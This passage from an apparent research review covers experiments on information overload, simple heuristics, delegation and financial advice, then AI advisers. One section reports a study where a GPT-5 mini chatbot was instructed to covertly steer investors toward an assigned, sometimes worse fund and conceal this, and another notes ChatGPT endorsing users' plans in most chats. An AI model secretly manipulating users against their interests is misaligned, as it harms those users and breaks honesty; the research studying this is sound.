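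The larger λ is, the less the stakes affect choices. The estimated λ was 1.66 for the less skilled half of participants and 0.76 for the more skilled half. If the money to invest doubles and the sure payment stays the same, the odds of investing rise by a factor of 2^(1/λ), which is about 1.5 for the less skilled and 2.5 for the more skilled. In simulations, this difference accounted for between 37% and all of the extra money that the less skilled lost, depending on what the researchers assumed about attitudes to risk.

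This shows only that the choices could have been sensible. In the model, everyone does the best they can given the cost of attention, so any failure to respond to the stakes is interpreted as a high cost. Someone who misunderstood the offer, or who always takes sure money on principle, would look the same. The less skilled also spent less time on each problem when they had no simple option, which could mean that attention was costly for them or that they didn't know what to do with more time. Either way, Carvalho and Silverman seem right to advise that whoever designs the simple option should make sure it suits the least skilled, because they are the most likely to take it whatever it is worth.

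### More facts about each option

Extra facts can make people feel better informed without changing their decisions. In *Information Illusion*, Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025) asked 196 business students to forecast the prices of three stocks three months ahead, with prizes for accuracy. For one stock, the students saw only a price chart and past returns. For another, they also saw figures from the company's accounts. For the third, they saw all of this, along with details such as the number of employees and the headquarters' location, and remarks that stock prices can depend on demand.

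The students rated how much of the relevant information they had on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating rose from 4.0 to 5.2 to 5.7 as they got more facts about a stock, but neither their forecasts nor their accuracy changed. Everyone saw the stock with the fewest facts first, so the first increase may partly reflect the order. The other two stocks came in random order, which makes the increase from 5.2 to 5.7 more reliable. It is less surprising that accuracy did not improve, since stock prices three months ahead are very hard to forecast with any amount of information.

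An extra fact harms decisions more when it favors a different choice from the fact that matters. Scholl (2022) tested this on a nationally representative panel in *Choice Set Complexity*, a working paper from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Participants divided a hypothetical $10,000 among five funds, knowing they would be paid more if their investments performed better. All five funds tracked the same index of American shares, so the best choice was to put all the money in the fund with the lowest fee. Participants also saw each fund's return since it began, which depended mostly on its starting date and said almost nothing about its quality.

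Every menu had five funds, but the relationship between fees and past returns varied. The funds with the highest past returns were the cheapest ones on the easiest menus and the expensive ones on the hardest. Scholl scored each portfolio from 0 (everything in the cheapest fund) to 100 (everything in the most expensive). The average score in the first round was 31, and moving from the easiest menus to the hardest raised the score by 16 to 20 points.

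Because of a mistake in the first round, its 4,021 participants saw only 284 of the 792 possible menus, and people with hard menus differed somewhat in education and income from people with easy ones. Scholl therefore repeated the experiment with 2,890 people and proper random assignment, and got nearly the same result. In both rounds, about a third of participants weren't shown the past returns. For them, the difference between easy and hard menus largely disappeared, so the misleading past returns do seem to have caused it.

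Very few people followed the best strategy. Scholl used a computer to sort the portfolios into groups, and in the largest, with almost half of them, people spread their money fairly evenly over the five funds. Another 13% chased past returns, and 9% put nearly everything into the cheapest fund. Spreading the money evenly is a heuristic that worked tolerably on these menus because it guaranteed an average fee. It did better than putting most of the money into the most expensive fund, as 6% did. Difficulty was mostly not the reason people spread their money, since the average portfolio held only about a third of a fund more on the hardest menus than on the easiest.

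Scholl projects that the effect would cost an investor 63,000 dollars over 25 years on an initial 100,000. The projection assumes a return of 13% a year, at which 100,000 dollars grows to more than 2 million. The loss is therefore only about 3% of the final balance, though still worth avoiding.

Telling investors which information to use seems to work better than warning them not to rely on past returns. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton ran two experiments, one with 400 experienced investors and one with 596 people who had never invested, and both groups persistently chased past performance. The standard regulatory disclaimer did not change how often they chose the low-fee fund, but in the second experiment, a message highlighting the benefits of low-fee funds helped.

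### Missing information

When information is scarce, people who think carefully have less to analyse. In *Time Is Money* (2021), psychologists at Reichman University in Israel compared careful and intuitive financial choices. They told one group that research had shown that intuition leads to the best decisions, and asked them to answer within five seconds. They told the other group the same about logical analysis, and asked them to take at least 30 seconds.

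People who had all the information made better choices when they thought carefully. In the first study, 98 students answered questions about everyday finance, such as whether to pay for a holiday by interest-free instalments or with a bank loan. The careful group chose the better option 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the intuitive group. For choices between lotteries, the figures were 74% and 56%.

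The advantage disappeared in two studies in which people repeatedly chose which of two debts to pay off. The intuitive group chose correctly 64% of the time in one study and 67% in the other, compared with 58% and 63% for the careful group, but neither difference was statistically significant. The psychologists suggest that careful thinkers gave weight to irrelevant facts. This is plausible because the right answer depended only on the interest rate, not the size of the debts.

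The last study looked at missing information. Over 20 rounds, 136 people chose between a savings plan with a fixed interest rate and one with a variable rate that paid more on average. Some learned the relevant rate after every round, and others only after every second round. With full feedback, the careful group chose the better plan 71% of the time and the intuitive group 54%. With half the feedback missing, the figures were 57% and 56%, not much better than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

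The evidence that deliberation is useless when information is incomplete is weak. Each of the study's four groups had fewer than 40 people, and the test of whether missing feedback changed the benefit of careful thought fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Another result suggests that deliberation can help, since people who described themselves as analytical did better than the rest when feedback was missing, but no better when it was complete. An analytical habit of mind may be more useful than an instruction to take 30 seconds. The instruction also combined time to think with advice about how to think, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

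### When a simple rule is accurate

Ignoring information can sometimes improve financial choices, although so far it has mostly looked like a failure. Someone who looked only at interest rates would have got every debt question right, and someone who looked only at fees would have beaten almost everyone in Scholl's experiment. Some psychologists argue that heuristics are often accurate as well as quick, if they suit the problem.

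The best-known example is "take the best". An investor choosing between two funds first compares them on the most predictive fact, or cue. If one fund is better on that cue, the investor chooses it and stops. If the funds are equal, the investor compares them on the next most predictive cue, and so on.

Ackert, Church and Tkac (2011) tested whether people do this in *An Experimental Examination of Fast and Frugal Mutual Fund Picking*. Participants saw several cues about pairs of funds and predicted which fund in each pair would return more the following year. They relied heavily on the cue that predicted best, as the rule implies. However, they had been able to learn which cues were useful, a chance real investors seldom get. In an earlier fund-prediction experiment, *An Experimental Examination of Heuristic-Based Decision-Making in a Financial Setting* (2010), the same researchers compared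 four groups with very different amounts of financial education, then tightened the time limit and raised the cost of deciding. The groups behaved differently but performed about equally well. More financial education evidently didn't help much on that task, perhaps because a few cues contained most of the useful information.

Relying on one cue gives the same choice as weighing all of them when that cue outweighs the others combined. Suppose two funds are compared on three yes-or-no cues whose correct weights are 4, 2 and 1. A fund that wins on the first cue and loses on the other two still wins by 4 to 3, so the take-the-best rule always agrees with a full weighing. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, the same fund loses by 4 to 3, but take-the-best still chooses it.

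A simple rule can even beat a full weighing when people have to learn the weights from limited experience. Suppose a minor cue really shifts returns by b percentage points, and returns also vary by σ points for reasons that nobody can predict. Ignoring the cue adds b² to the average squared error of a forecast. Estimating its weight from n past cases adds roughly σ²/n instead, because the estimate will be off by chance. Ignoring the cue is therefore better whenever

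n < σ²/b²

If b is 1 and σ is 15, that means any number of cases below 225. Very few investors have compared 225 funds and recorded the results, so most of them would do better to ignore a cue that weak, even though it contains real information. (This assumes that the cue is unrelated to the others. If it mostly repeats what they show, there is even less reason to use it.)

A simple rule helps only if it relies on the right cue. Chasing past returns is as simple as buying the cheapest fund, but only buying the cheapest fund worked in Scholl's experiment. Scholl also asked participants whether higher fees mean lower returns after fees, which is generally true of funds. Only 17% said yes. Hard menus raised the fees they paid, but by about two-thirds less than for other participants. This belief wasn't randomly assigned, so they may also have been better investors in other ways. Still, the result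 suggests that knowing one accurate rule can protect people from a confusing menu about as well as expertise does. Scholl found a comparable benefit from financial knowledge only among the top 6.5% of scorers on a test of it.

The rule "do what the expert says" also relies on a single cue. It works well when the expert's opinion is more informative than all the other evidence the person could weigh, and fails when the expert is wrong and the other evidence would have shown it. Overload makes the rule more attractive, because an investor who can't tell which of eleven facts about a fund matters may still feel able to judge whether an adviser is good. The investor may even prefer to hand over the whole decision.

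## Why investors follow advisers or hand decisions to them

An investor may hand a decision to someone else to save effort, or because the other person will probably decide better. Both reasons should matter more as the choice gets harder. Some investors want someone to blame if they lose money, and some copy whoever earned the most last year, but these motives have less to do with difficulty. Simplifying the choice by offering fewer funds therefore won't do much for an investor who mainly wants to avoid blame.

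Some of the experiments that try to separate these motives study delegation, in which people give the decision to someone else. Others study people who hear advice and then decide themselves.

### Paying a stranger to choose heads or tails

Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, report two online experiments with 789 people in Britain. Everyone chose between investments whose payoff depended on a coin toss, at three levels of difficulty:

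- The trivial task offered two lotteries that were identical except that one paid on heads what the other paid on tails.
- The simple task offered six lotteries, two of which were plainly worse than another on the list.
- The complex task used the same six lotteries, but participants had to divide their money among them with sliders.

At each level, participants made four choices themselves. For the fifth, they could pay to copy what one of five earlier participants had chosen. The fee was 10 pence for some people and £1 for others. Everyone saw how much risk each potential delegate tended to take. Some also saw a rating of the delegates' decision quality, some saw how much the delegates had earned, and some saw both. In the first experiment, with 589 people, these shares delegated:

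| Shown about the delegates | Fee | Trivial | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 10p | 54.1% | 60.2% | 71.4% |
| Quality | £1 | 43.9% | 40.8% | 60.2% |
| Earnings | 10p | 50.5% | 50.5% | 63.9% |
| Earnings | £1 | 54.5% | 51.5% | 65.7% |
| Both | 10p | 48.0% | 57.1% | 52.0% |
| Both | £1 | 51.5% | 47.5% | 56.6% |

Averaged over the six groups, 50% of participants agreed to pay a stranger to make the trivial choice, between heads and tails, while 51% delegated the simple choice and 62% the complex one.

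Skill makes no difference in the trivial task, and the task takes almost no effort, so getting a better result or saving work isn't a sensible reason to delegate it. Freer and colleagues attribute this delegation to "blame shifting", their term for any wish to avoid making a decision.

A second experiment tested whether people had delegated simply to skip some work. Its 200 new participants had to make the fifth choice themselves before they could replace it with a delegate's, so delegating now added effort instead of saving it. If saving effort had been the main motive, delegation should have fallen sharply. The delegation rate was about 7 percentage points lower than among people who had seen the same information in the first experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants who had answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt, the rate hardly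 changed. The second experiment took place more than two years after the first, so this comparison is less reliable than if participants had been randomly assigned to the two experiments.

"Blame shifting" is mostly a label for the delegation that remains unexplained after the researchers have ruled out other motives. People who said they were more inclined to blame others delegated more often, which supports the label. But some participants may have believed that a highly rated delegate would be better even at calling a coin toss. The kind of delegate people picked didn't depend on the task's complexity, so they seem to have looked for a good record even where skill was useless.

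The 11 extra points for the complex task suggest that some people do delegate to escape hard decisions or to get them right. Freer and colleagues estimated how much each participant lost through poor choices, which is the most that a perfect delegate could have saved them. The average loss was 30 to 37 pence on simple tasks but only 8 or 9 pence on complex ones, where mistakes were easy to make but cost little. At a fee of £1, nobody could expect to gain financially by delegating the complex choice, yet about 60% did so.

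Many people also picked a poor delegate who had been lucky. Three of the five delegates had high quality ratings, and the other two had low ratings but higher earnings. Those earnings depended mainly on which of a delegate's choices the computer happened to pick for payment. When participants saw quality but not earnings, more than 90% of those who delegated picked a highly rated delegate. When they saw earnings but not quality, more than 90% picked one of the lucky ones. When they saw both, their choices split about evenly. The researchers selected the delegates so that quality and earnings would conflict. Real markets don't guarantee that conflict, but they do produce plenty of lucky investors.

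People also seemed less sensitive to the fee when they could see past earnings. Raising the fee to £1 cut delegation by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the task, when earnings were hidden, but had no consistent effect when they were visible. Freer and colleagues suggest that £1 looks small beside earnings of £2.50 to £8.50.

### Flat fees, shared fortunes and algorithms

The delegates in that experiment were ordinary members of an online panel. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020) recruited 408 Swedish finance professionals, and 550 members of the public to act as clients. Each client made 25 investment decisions and could then replace them with those of a professional or an algorithm, depending on the client's group. When the professional was paid a flat 200 kronor, 16.9% of clients delegated. The share was 25.9% when the professional would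 earn exactly what the client earned, and 37.9% when the delegate was an algorithm that aimed for the highest expected profit at whatever level of risk the client requested.

Since the clients had already done the work, none of them delegated to save effort. The gap between the first two groups suggests that clients expected better decisions from someone who shared their gains and losses. The algorithm's lead is harder to interpret because clients had a description of what it would maximise but none of what a professional would do.

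Trust in the relevant kind of adviser predicted delegation best. Clients whose trust was one standard deviation higher were about 12 percentage points more likely to delegate. Those who were one standard deviation more inclined to blame others were about 4.5 points more likely to delegate, and those whose own 25 decisions were one standard deviation better were about 4 points less likely. It makes sense for poor decision-makers to delegate more, because they have more to gain. Scores on financial literacy and numeracy tests made no detectable difference.

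These are correlations, and the one for trust may be too high because Holzmeister and colleagues asked about trust after the delegation decision. Some clients who had just delegated may have reported more trust to be consistent with their choice. The link with blame was clear only for flat-fee professionals, and the link with decision quality only for the algorithm, but neither link differed significantly between the groups.

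People can also refuse help that would certainly earn them more money. Ronayne and Sgroi (2018), in *Ignoring Good Advice*, had 1,503 people complete tasks and then choose whether to submit their own score or that of a higher-scoring adviser. About a quarter of the time, they submitted their own score and earned less. They rejected more skilful advisers more often than luckier ones, and were less likely to use highly paid advisers. Together with the finding that people paid for help with a coin toss, this suggests that expected results explain only part of how people use advisers.

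### Harder questions

In two studies reported in *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), Francesca Gino and Don Moore found that people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones, whether the advice arrived automatically or they had to seek it out. These results are relevant to information overload because overload makes decisions harder.

Participants guessed people's weight from photographs, and the advice was another participant's guess. Difficulty should have had little effect on how much they relied on advice, because it affects both people. The best weight to put on the advice is s_j² / (s_j² + s_a²), where s_j and s_a are the typical errors of the judge and the adviser. If a harder photograph doubles both errors, every term quadruples and the best weight is still 0.5.

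The finding is now in doubt. In June 2023, Harvard University placed Gino on leave and requested the retraction of four articles over concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Six of her co-authors later set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in her joint papers came from. In a November 2024 entry there, Moore wrote that he believed Gino had collected and analysed the data for the task-difficulty paper. He added that a replication had failed to confirm its results and that he was unsure whether its claims were true. Moore did not say that anyone had altered the data, but his doubts and the failed replication make the paper weak evidence.

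Better evidence comes from three preregistered experiments in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, by Bogert, Schecter and Watson. As a task became harder, people relied more on an algorithm's advice relative to advice from other people. In the first experiment, participants estimated how many people were in a picture, and the advice was always the correct answer, so relying on it more could only help them. None of the experiments involved investing, and a shift towards algorithms relative to other people doesn't show that people also rely more on human experts when tasks are harder.

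### Learning to follow the experts

In *Do investors optimize, follow heuristics, or listen to experts?*, Gehrig, Güth and colleagues (2008) tested whether poorly informed investors come to follow better informed ones. They put 192 students into groups of eight. In each of 45 rounds, everyone divided their money among three assets, only one of which would pay. Those who had backed it shared the whole pot in proportion to their stakes. In theory, the best plan is to give each asset a share of the money equal to its chance of paying, so an asset with a 55% chance gets 55%.

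Some groups contained one or three experts, who knew the probabilities. The other members could learn from the results of each round or buy a recommendation. Experts set their own fees and had to invest as they advised their clients to.

On average, more than 90% of the uninformed investors were willing to pay for advice. Only 29% got advice when one expert had a monopoly and fees were high, compared with 63% when three experts competed. With competition, the share rose from 50% in the first third of the experiment to 77% in the last.

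Clients followed the advice closely but not exactly. In the last third, the three assets' true chances were 15%, 30% and 55%. In the groups with three experts, the experts recommended investing 11%, 28% and 61% on average, and clients invested an average of 19%, 29% and 52%. The experts recommended putting too much in the most likely asset, and clients invested less in it than advised. As a result, the clients' average split was slightly closer to the right one than the advice was, although individual clients varied a good deal.

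Gehrig and colleagues call this behaviour the "expert heuristic". It was a good rule in their market because the experts knew more and lost money if their advice was bad. Real advisers don't always meet both conditions.

Clients still seem to have done some thinking of their own. They tended to put less money into the first asset just after it had paid off, as if it were now less likely to win again. Each round was independent, so this was a mistake (the gambler's fallacy). The experts made it too, despite knowing the probabilities, so clients could have picked it up by copying them. But the pattern remained after Gehrig and colleagues allowed for the advice each client had received, which suggests that clients were also reacting to the last result themselves.

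### Explanations or recommendations

An investor who doesn't understand a choice can ask for an explanation or a recommendation. In *Explanations or Advice*, Sprenger (2016) had 66 students choose the bank accounts, credit cards and other products that best met a list of criteria. All of them could buy explanations of technical terms for 20 cents each, and 37 could also buy recommendations from earlier participants. A recommendation cost 80 cents if the earlier participant had answered every question on a financial literacy test correctly, and 40 cents if that person had only claimed to know a lot. Only two students bought a 40-cent recommendation.

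| Average number bought | Less literate students | More literate students |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, when nothing else was on sale | 2.36 | 5.33 |
| Explanations, when recommendations were also on sale | 4.18 | 3.57 |
| Recommendations | 1.18 | 0.38 |

When students could buy only explanations, the less literate ones, who most needed them, bought fewer than half as many as the more literate ones. Sprenger suggests that explanations are hard to use without some prior knowledge. When recommendations were also available, the less literate students bought about three times as many of them as the more literate students did. They didn't use recommendations as a replacement for understanding, because they also bought more explanations than the less literate students who could buy only explanations.

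These findings are tentative because the study had only 66 students. Twelve of the 18 women who could buy recommendations had low literacy scores, compared with 4 of the 19 men, and women bought more recommendations. The effect of literacy on buying recommendations disappeared once Sprenger accounted for gender. Among the less literate, those who judged their own knowledge accurately spent more than 56% of their information money on recommendations, while those who overrated it spent 30%. People may need to recognize that they know too little before they look for an adviser.

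### Advice that investors can't judge

Someone who takes a recommendation without being able to follow the reasoning depends on the adviser to be right. *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar and Sun, 2025) examined this in a 2012 experiment with 521 people in the Boston area. Participants watched short videos of actors playing financial advisers. In each video, the adviser recommended either a "passive" strategy (buying cheap index funds, which track the whole market) or an "active" one (paying skilled managers to pick stocks and time the market). Most academic research favours the passive strategy for ordinary investors.

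Before and after the video, participants ranked seven elements of an investment strategy by importance. Schoar and Sun turned the rankings into a score from −4 (strongly active) to +4 (strongly passive). They counted participants who answered at least six of eight test questions correctly as financially literate.

Financially literate people who had favoured active investing moved 2.8 points towards the passive view after watching the passive video. Those who had favoured passive investing moved only 0.85 points the other way after the active video. Less literate people moved 3.3 points after the passive video and 2.3 points after the active one. Changes clustered around zero among people whose video agreed with their existing view, so answering the same question twice doesn't explain the shifts.

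The less literate participants also rated all the advice about equally good, but they did pay attention to the adviser's motives. Participants moved 0.77 points further towards the recommendation when the actor playing the adviser said they earned a flat fee rather than commission, and the effect was stronger among the less literate. This fits the idea that people who can't assess advice rely on what they can assess about the adviser. That strategy is reasonable, but it doesn't protect them from an adviser who is honest and mistaken.

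Participants also chose a fund, knowing that they might win $3,000 invested in it. The active video made people who had favoured passive investing 47 percentage points more likely to choose an actively managed fund. Schoar and Sun had paired each active fund with an index fund that had about the same risk and the same return after fees, so this wasn't over-reliance. The experiment shows that less literate investors are easier to move in either direction, and how much that costs them depends on who is advising them.

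### Overload and expert advice in one experiment

The case that overloaded investors defer more to experts rests on separate studies of overload and of advice. Most of the experiments with long menus of options or hard arithmetic had no adviser, and some found that people turned to a default fund or a sure payment. Most of the experiments with advisers did not vary how much information people had to handle.

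Freer and colleagues come closest to combining the two, because they varied complexity while offering help. Both tasks used the same six lotteries, and delegation rose from 51% in the simple task to 62% in the complex one. But the delegates were other participants, not experts, and people could only copy a delegate's choice or ignore it. The complex task also had a more awkward screen. The result makes it more plausible that overload increases deference to experts, but the study didn't test this.

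A direct test would need at least four groups, with either a short or a long menu and with or without an expert's recommendation. The expert would also have to be wrong sometimes. The groups without advice are essential because overload changes choices by itself. In Carvalho and Silverman's experiment, people took less risk when choosing among five assets instead of two. If a cautious adviser like the Emory economist had been on the screen, people with five assets would have agreed with him more often than people with two, even if they had ignored his advice.

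## When the financial adviser is an AI

Most of the advisers in the experiments so far were human, but many investors now ask a chatbot. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 British retail investors, 54% of whom said they had used AI to get information about investments. Experiments with human advisers will understate how far people defer to AI if people follow an AI more readily than a person, and overstate it if they distrust AI.

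### A chatbot with a favourite fund

Greubel and colleagues ran their experiment online in April and May 2026. Investors received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. They chose a single amount to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and otherwise fell by 10%.

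Only after choosing an amount did investors see what two funds tracking this index would charge. Fund A took 2 units out of each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units out of each payment and 3% of the final value. Someone who pays in x units per period therefore ends up with

Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × growth

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth

Growth is the same for both funds, so whichever is ahead without it stays ahead, however the index moves. Which fund that is depends on x:

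| Paid in per period | Fund A, before growth | Fund B, before growth | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.38 | 13.58 | A |
| 50 | 43.68 | 42.68 | A |
| 66 | 58.24 | 58.20 | A |
| 67 | 59.15 | 59.17 | B |
| 100 | 89.18 | 91.18 | B |

Arithmetic settles which fund is better, but the choice looks like a matter of taste or of where the market will go because each fund is cheaper on one fee. People who compare real funds often use the percentage fee as a shortcut. Here that always favours Fund B, which is the wrong choice for anyone paying in 66 units or less.

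Without advice, 63.7% of 300 investors picked the better fund. Other investors first had to discuss the choice with an adviser, in a chat of up to ten messages each. For some, the adviser was a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small, fast OpenAI model. It had details of how much the investor was paying in and what both funds charged. When the researchers simply asked the model which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 cases. In the experiment, however, a random draw decided which fund it should promote. The researchers instructed it to steer undecided investors subtly towards that fund and never reveal this.

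| Adviser | Investors | Correct choices, better fund promoted | Correct choices, worse fund promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 600 | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 600 | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 600 | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-described professional | 200 | 82.2% | 38.4% |

*Without advice, 63.7% chose correctly.*

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. About 66% of investors followed its bad advice, but some 36% would have picked the worse fund anyway, so the 29-point drop is a fairer measure of the harm. Bad advice also had more room to change the result, because most people chose correctly without advice. Investors resisted bad advice somewhat better than good advice once this difference is taken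 into account, but not nearly well enough: on net, good advice removed about 65% of the mistakes, and bad advice turned about 46% of the correct choices into mistakes.

The stakes were tiny, which makes it harder to apply these results to real savings. For someone paying in 100 units per period, choosing the wrong fund reduced the final value by about 2%, or roughly 6 pence on average under the experiment's payment rule. Accepting a chatbot's advice without checking it is a reasonable way to save effort when so little money is at stake. People choosing a pension have much more reason to check, although real fees are also harder to compare.

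The researchers also split investors by how much they had paid in. Without advice, 87.7% of those for whom Fund B was better chose correctly, compared with 28.1% of those for whom Fund A was better. So most people in both groups chose Fund B, probably because many of them went by the percentage fee. When the neutral chatbot promoted Fund A, the share choosing correctly rose to 74.4% among those for whom Fund A was better and fell to 48.4% among those for whom Fund B was better.

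Greubel and colleagues take this last result as a sign that financial literacy may not protect people from biased AI advice, since the first group was more literate on average. That may be true, but many in this group were probably right because a rule of thumb happened to suit the amount they had chosen. Someone who prefers a fund for its low percentage fee, without having calculated the total fees, has little basis for objecting when a chatbot points out that the other fund charges less on every payment.

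### Disclosing the bank's interest

The second chatbot in the table appeared as a service from the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. The researchers expected investors to be warier because they knew the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but the bank's chatbot influenced them about as much as the neutral one. This result does not rule out a modest benefit from disclosure. When the worse fund was promoted, correct choices were 0.8 points higher with the bank's chatbot than with the neutral one, and the standard error implies a 95% range from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher.

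The disclosure omitted the most useful fact, the identity of the fund that earned the bank its bonus. Investors could still have inferred that the bank had a reason to recommend that fund whatever its merits, so the recommendation was poor evidence and only arguments they could check should count. But each fund did have one fee that was lower than the other fund's, so an adviser could argue for either without saying anything false.

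People sometimes take an adviser's motives into account. Schoar and Sun's participants moved further towards advice when the adviser mentioned a flat fee instead of commission. But disclosure also failed in another 2026 experiment, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, which Greubel and colleagues cite. Persuasive chatbots got people to choose more sponsored products, and an explicit notice of sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

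The European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests the AI serves. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms check the recommendation itself. A firm should not recommend a product if an equivalent one would never pay less and would sometimes pay more, unless it can document why the product suits this particular client. That rule would have caught all the bad advice in their experiment, but it would catch less in real markets, where two products are seldom so alike.

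### Why the chatbot did better than people

The human advisers also earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote, and investors knew the advisers had something to gain. The advisers still had less influence than the bank's chatbot. The rate of correct choices was 9.9 points lower with a human adviser than with the chatbot when the promoted fund was the better one, and 13.6 points higher when the promoted fund was the worse one.

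Most of these advisers were ordinary participants, who may have found the arithmetic as hard as the investors did. Those who said they worked as financial advisers came closer to the AI. With both chatbots pooled, the AI led them by 6.4 points for the better fund, which is significant only at the 10% level, and by 3.6 points for the worse fund, which could easily be chance. There is good evidence that AI is more persuasive than ordinary people, but only weak evidence that it is more persuasive than professionals.

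The researchers analysed the 2,000 chats to find out what gave the AI its advantage, but the number of messages, the kinds of argument and measures of tone and style didn't explain it. Investors most often sent just one message to either kind of adviser. The AI argued from fees in 91% of chats and human advisers did so in 81%, but the AI still led by nearly 10 points after the researchers allowed for such differences in argument.

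A rating of persuasiveness accounted for more of the AI's lead. GPT-5 mini read each chat without knowing whether the adviser was human and rated the adviser's persuasiveness from 1 to 9. The AI averaged 6.2 and humans 4.7. In the 1,644 chats that also had language scores, the AI's success rate was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of humans. The gap was 2.2 points after the researchers controlled for persuasiveness, and 6.3 points when they also controlled for style.

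This explains less than it seems to. The same model rated the chats and wrote the AI's half of them, although a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. The raters could also see the investors' replies, and the researchers could only instruct them to disregard any sign in those replies that the advice had worked. A high score also doesn't show why the advice was persuasive, which might have been because it was clearer or better organised. Investors knew they were talking to an AI, and some of its lead may have come from their expecting it to be good with numbers rather than from what it said. To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of knowing its source, researchers would have to label AI-written advice as human and human-written advice as AI.

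### When the AI has nothing to sell

An AI adviser that hasn't been told to promote anything seems to influence people about as much as other advisers do. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could revise their own. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from one GPT model, and half saw a more cautious one that another GPT model produced from the same information.

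About 37% of the difference between the cautious and aggressive chatbots' recommendations carried over into people's final pension portfolios. That is close to the 39% that Bailey and colleagues found for advice in general, although the measures differ. Most participants (81%) revised their choice, typically moving about halfway to the recommendation. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference. People who received the aggressive advice took more risk than those who received the cautious advice, but their return for the risk they took was no better or worse.

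In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI adviser had no measurable effect on how much people gave to charity. About 420 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The average donation was £25.80 in the ChatGPT group, £28.30 in the group that talked to another participant and £30.40 in the group that talked to nobody, and these differences could be due to chance. Yet people rated ChatGPT as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing.

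ChatGPT hardly pushed people, so this doesn't show that they can resist an AI. It endorsed the person's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, against £35.90 for humans. An adviser that mostly agrees with people is unlikely to change their minds, however much they like it. Maier and colleagues also asked the model directly how it would split the money, and it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so its own answer was a poor guide to the advice people got. The ratings are also a poor guide to how much the advice influenced people.

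### Paying for stock forecasts

People may also overvalue an AI's advice before they have seen any of it. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked 311 students in Osaka to look at a year of a stock's prices and forecast the price 30 days later. They had 40 seconds per chart. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error reduced the score by one. After ten charts, the students went through the same ten again and could buy advice. Depending on their group, they were offered a machine-learning algorithm's forecast, the average forecast of 198 professional analysts or the average forecast of 233 other students.

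Each participant named the most they would pay for a forecast, from 0 to 10 points, and the computer drew a random price for each chart. Anyone whose limit was at least as high as the price bought the forecast at that price. Because the limit affected whether participants bought but not how much they paid, their best strategy was to name what the forecast was worth to them.

| | Algorithm | Analysts | Other students |
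|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit | 4.97 | 4.21 | 3.02 |
| Weight given to purchased advice | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Improvement in points with advice | 0.07 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Gain or loss after paying for it | −3.08 | −2.17 | −1.43 |
| Highest limit that avoided an average loss | 0 | 1.94 | 1.11 |

Participants offered the most for the advice that helped least, though the difference in price between the algorithm and the analysts was significant only at the 10% level. They had no information about any source's accuracy, so their initial mistake is understandable. The weights placed on advice are far above the usual 0.3 or 0.4, probably partly because they include only people who wanted the advice enough to pay for it. Hanaki and colleagues also left out the roughly 10% of cases in which people moved away from the advice or overshot it.

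The second experiment, with 201 students in February 2026, tested whether better feedback would correct how much people were willing to pay for advice. Participants made 20 forecasts and set a new limit on what they would pay each time. After every round they saw the true price, the error in the advice and how many points they would have gained or lost by copying it. They saw this whether or not they had bought the advice, so people with low limits could learn as much as the rest. They had to earn the points they spent by doing a dull task with sliders on a screen. There was no time limit.

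Participants did lower their limits, but only by 0.03 to 0.05 points per round, or about a point at most over the whole session. They kept losing money on advice, especially the algorithm's. Those who could buy from the algorithm raised their limits when its advice had improved their forecasts, but didn't respond to whether the improvement had been worth the price. Their unaided forecasts got better by about two points between the first ten rounds and the last ten, so the advice could improve them less. In the last ten rounds, the algorithm no longer helped by any detectable amount.

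Stock prices a month ahead are close to unpredictable, so it is hard to learn from this task whether an adviser is good. Poor advice will often turn out right by luck, and 20 rounds may be too few to distinguish it from good advice. People might learn faster in tasks where a good adviser is almost always right and a bad one isn't. Still, Hanaki and colleagues calculated the gains and losses for participants every round, which is more help than most people get when judging an adviser.

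Describing the algorithm or the analysts in detail had no significant effect on what people paid or how closely they followed the advice. But people gave the analysts' advice more weight this time (0.71 to 0.77) than the algorithm's (0.59 to 0.62). That could be distrust of algorithms, but it may have been good judgement, because the analysts' advice was also more useful.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

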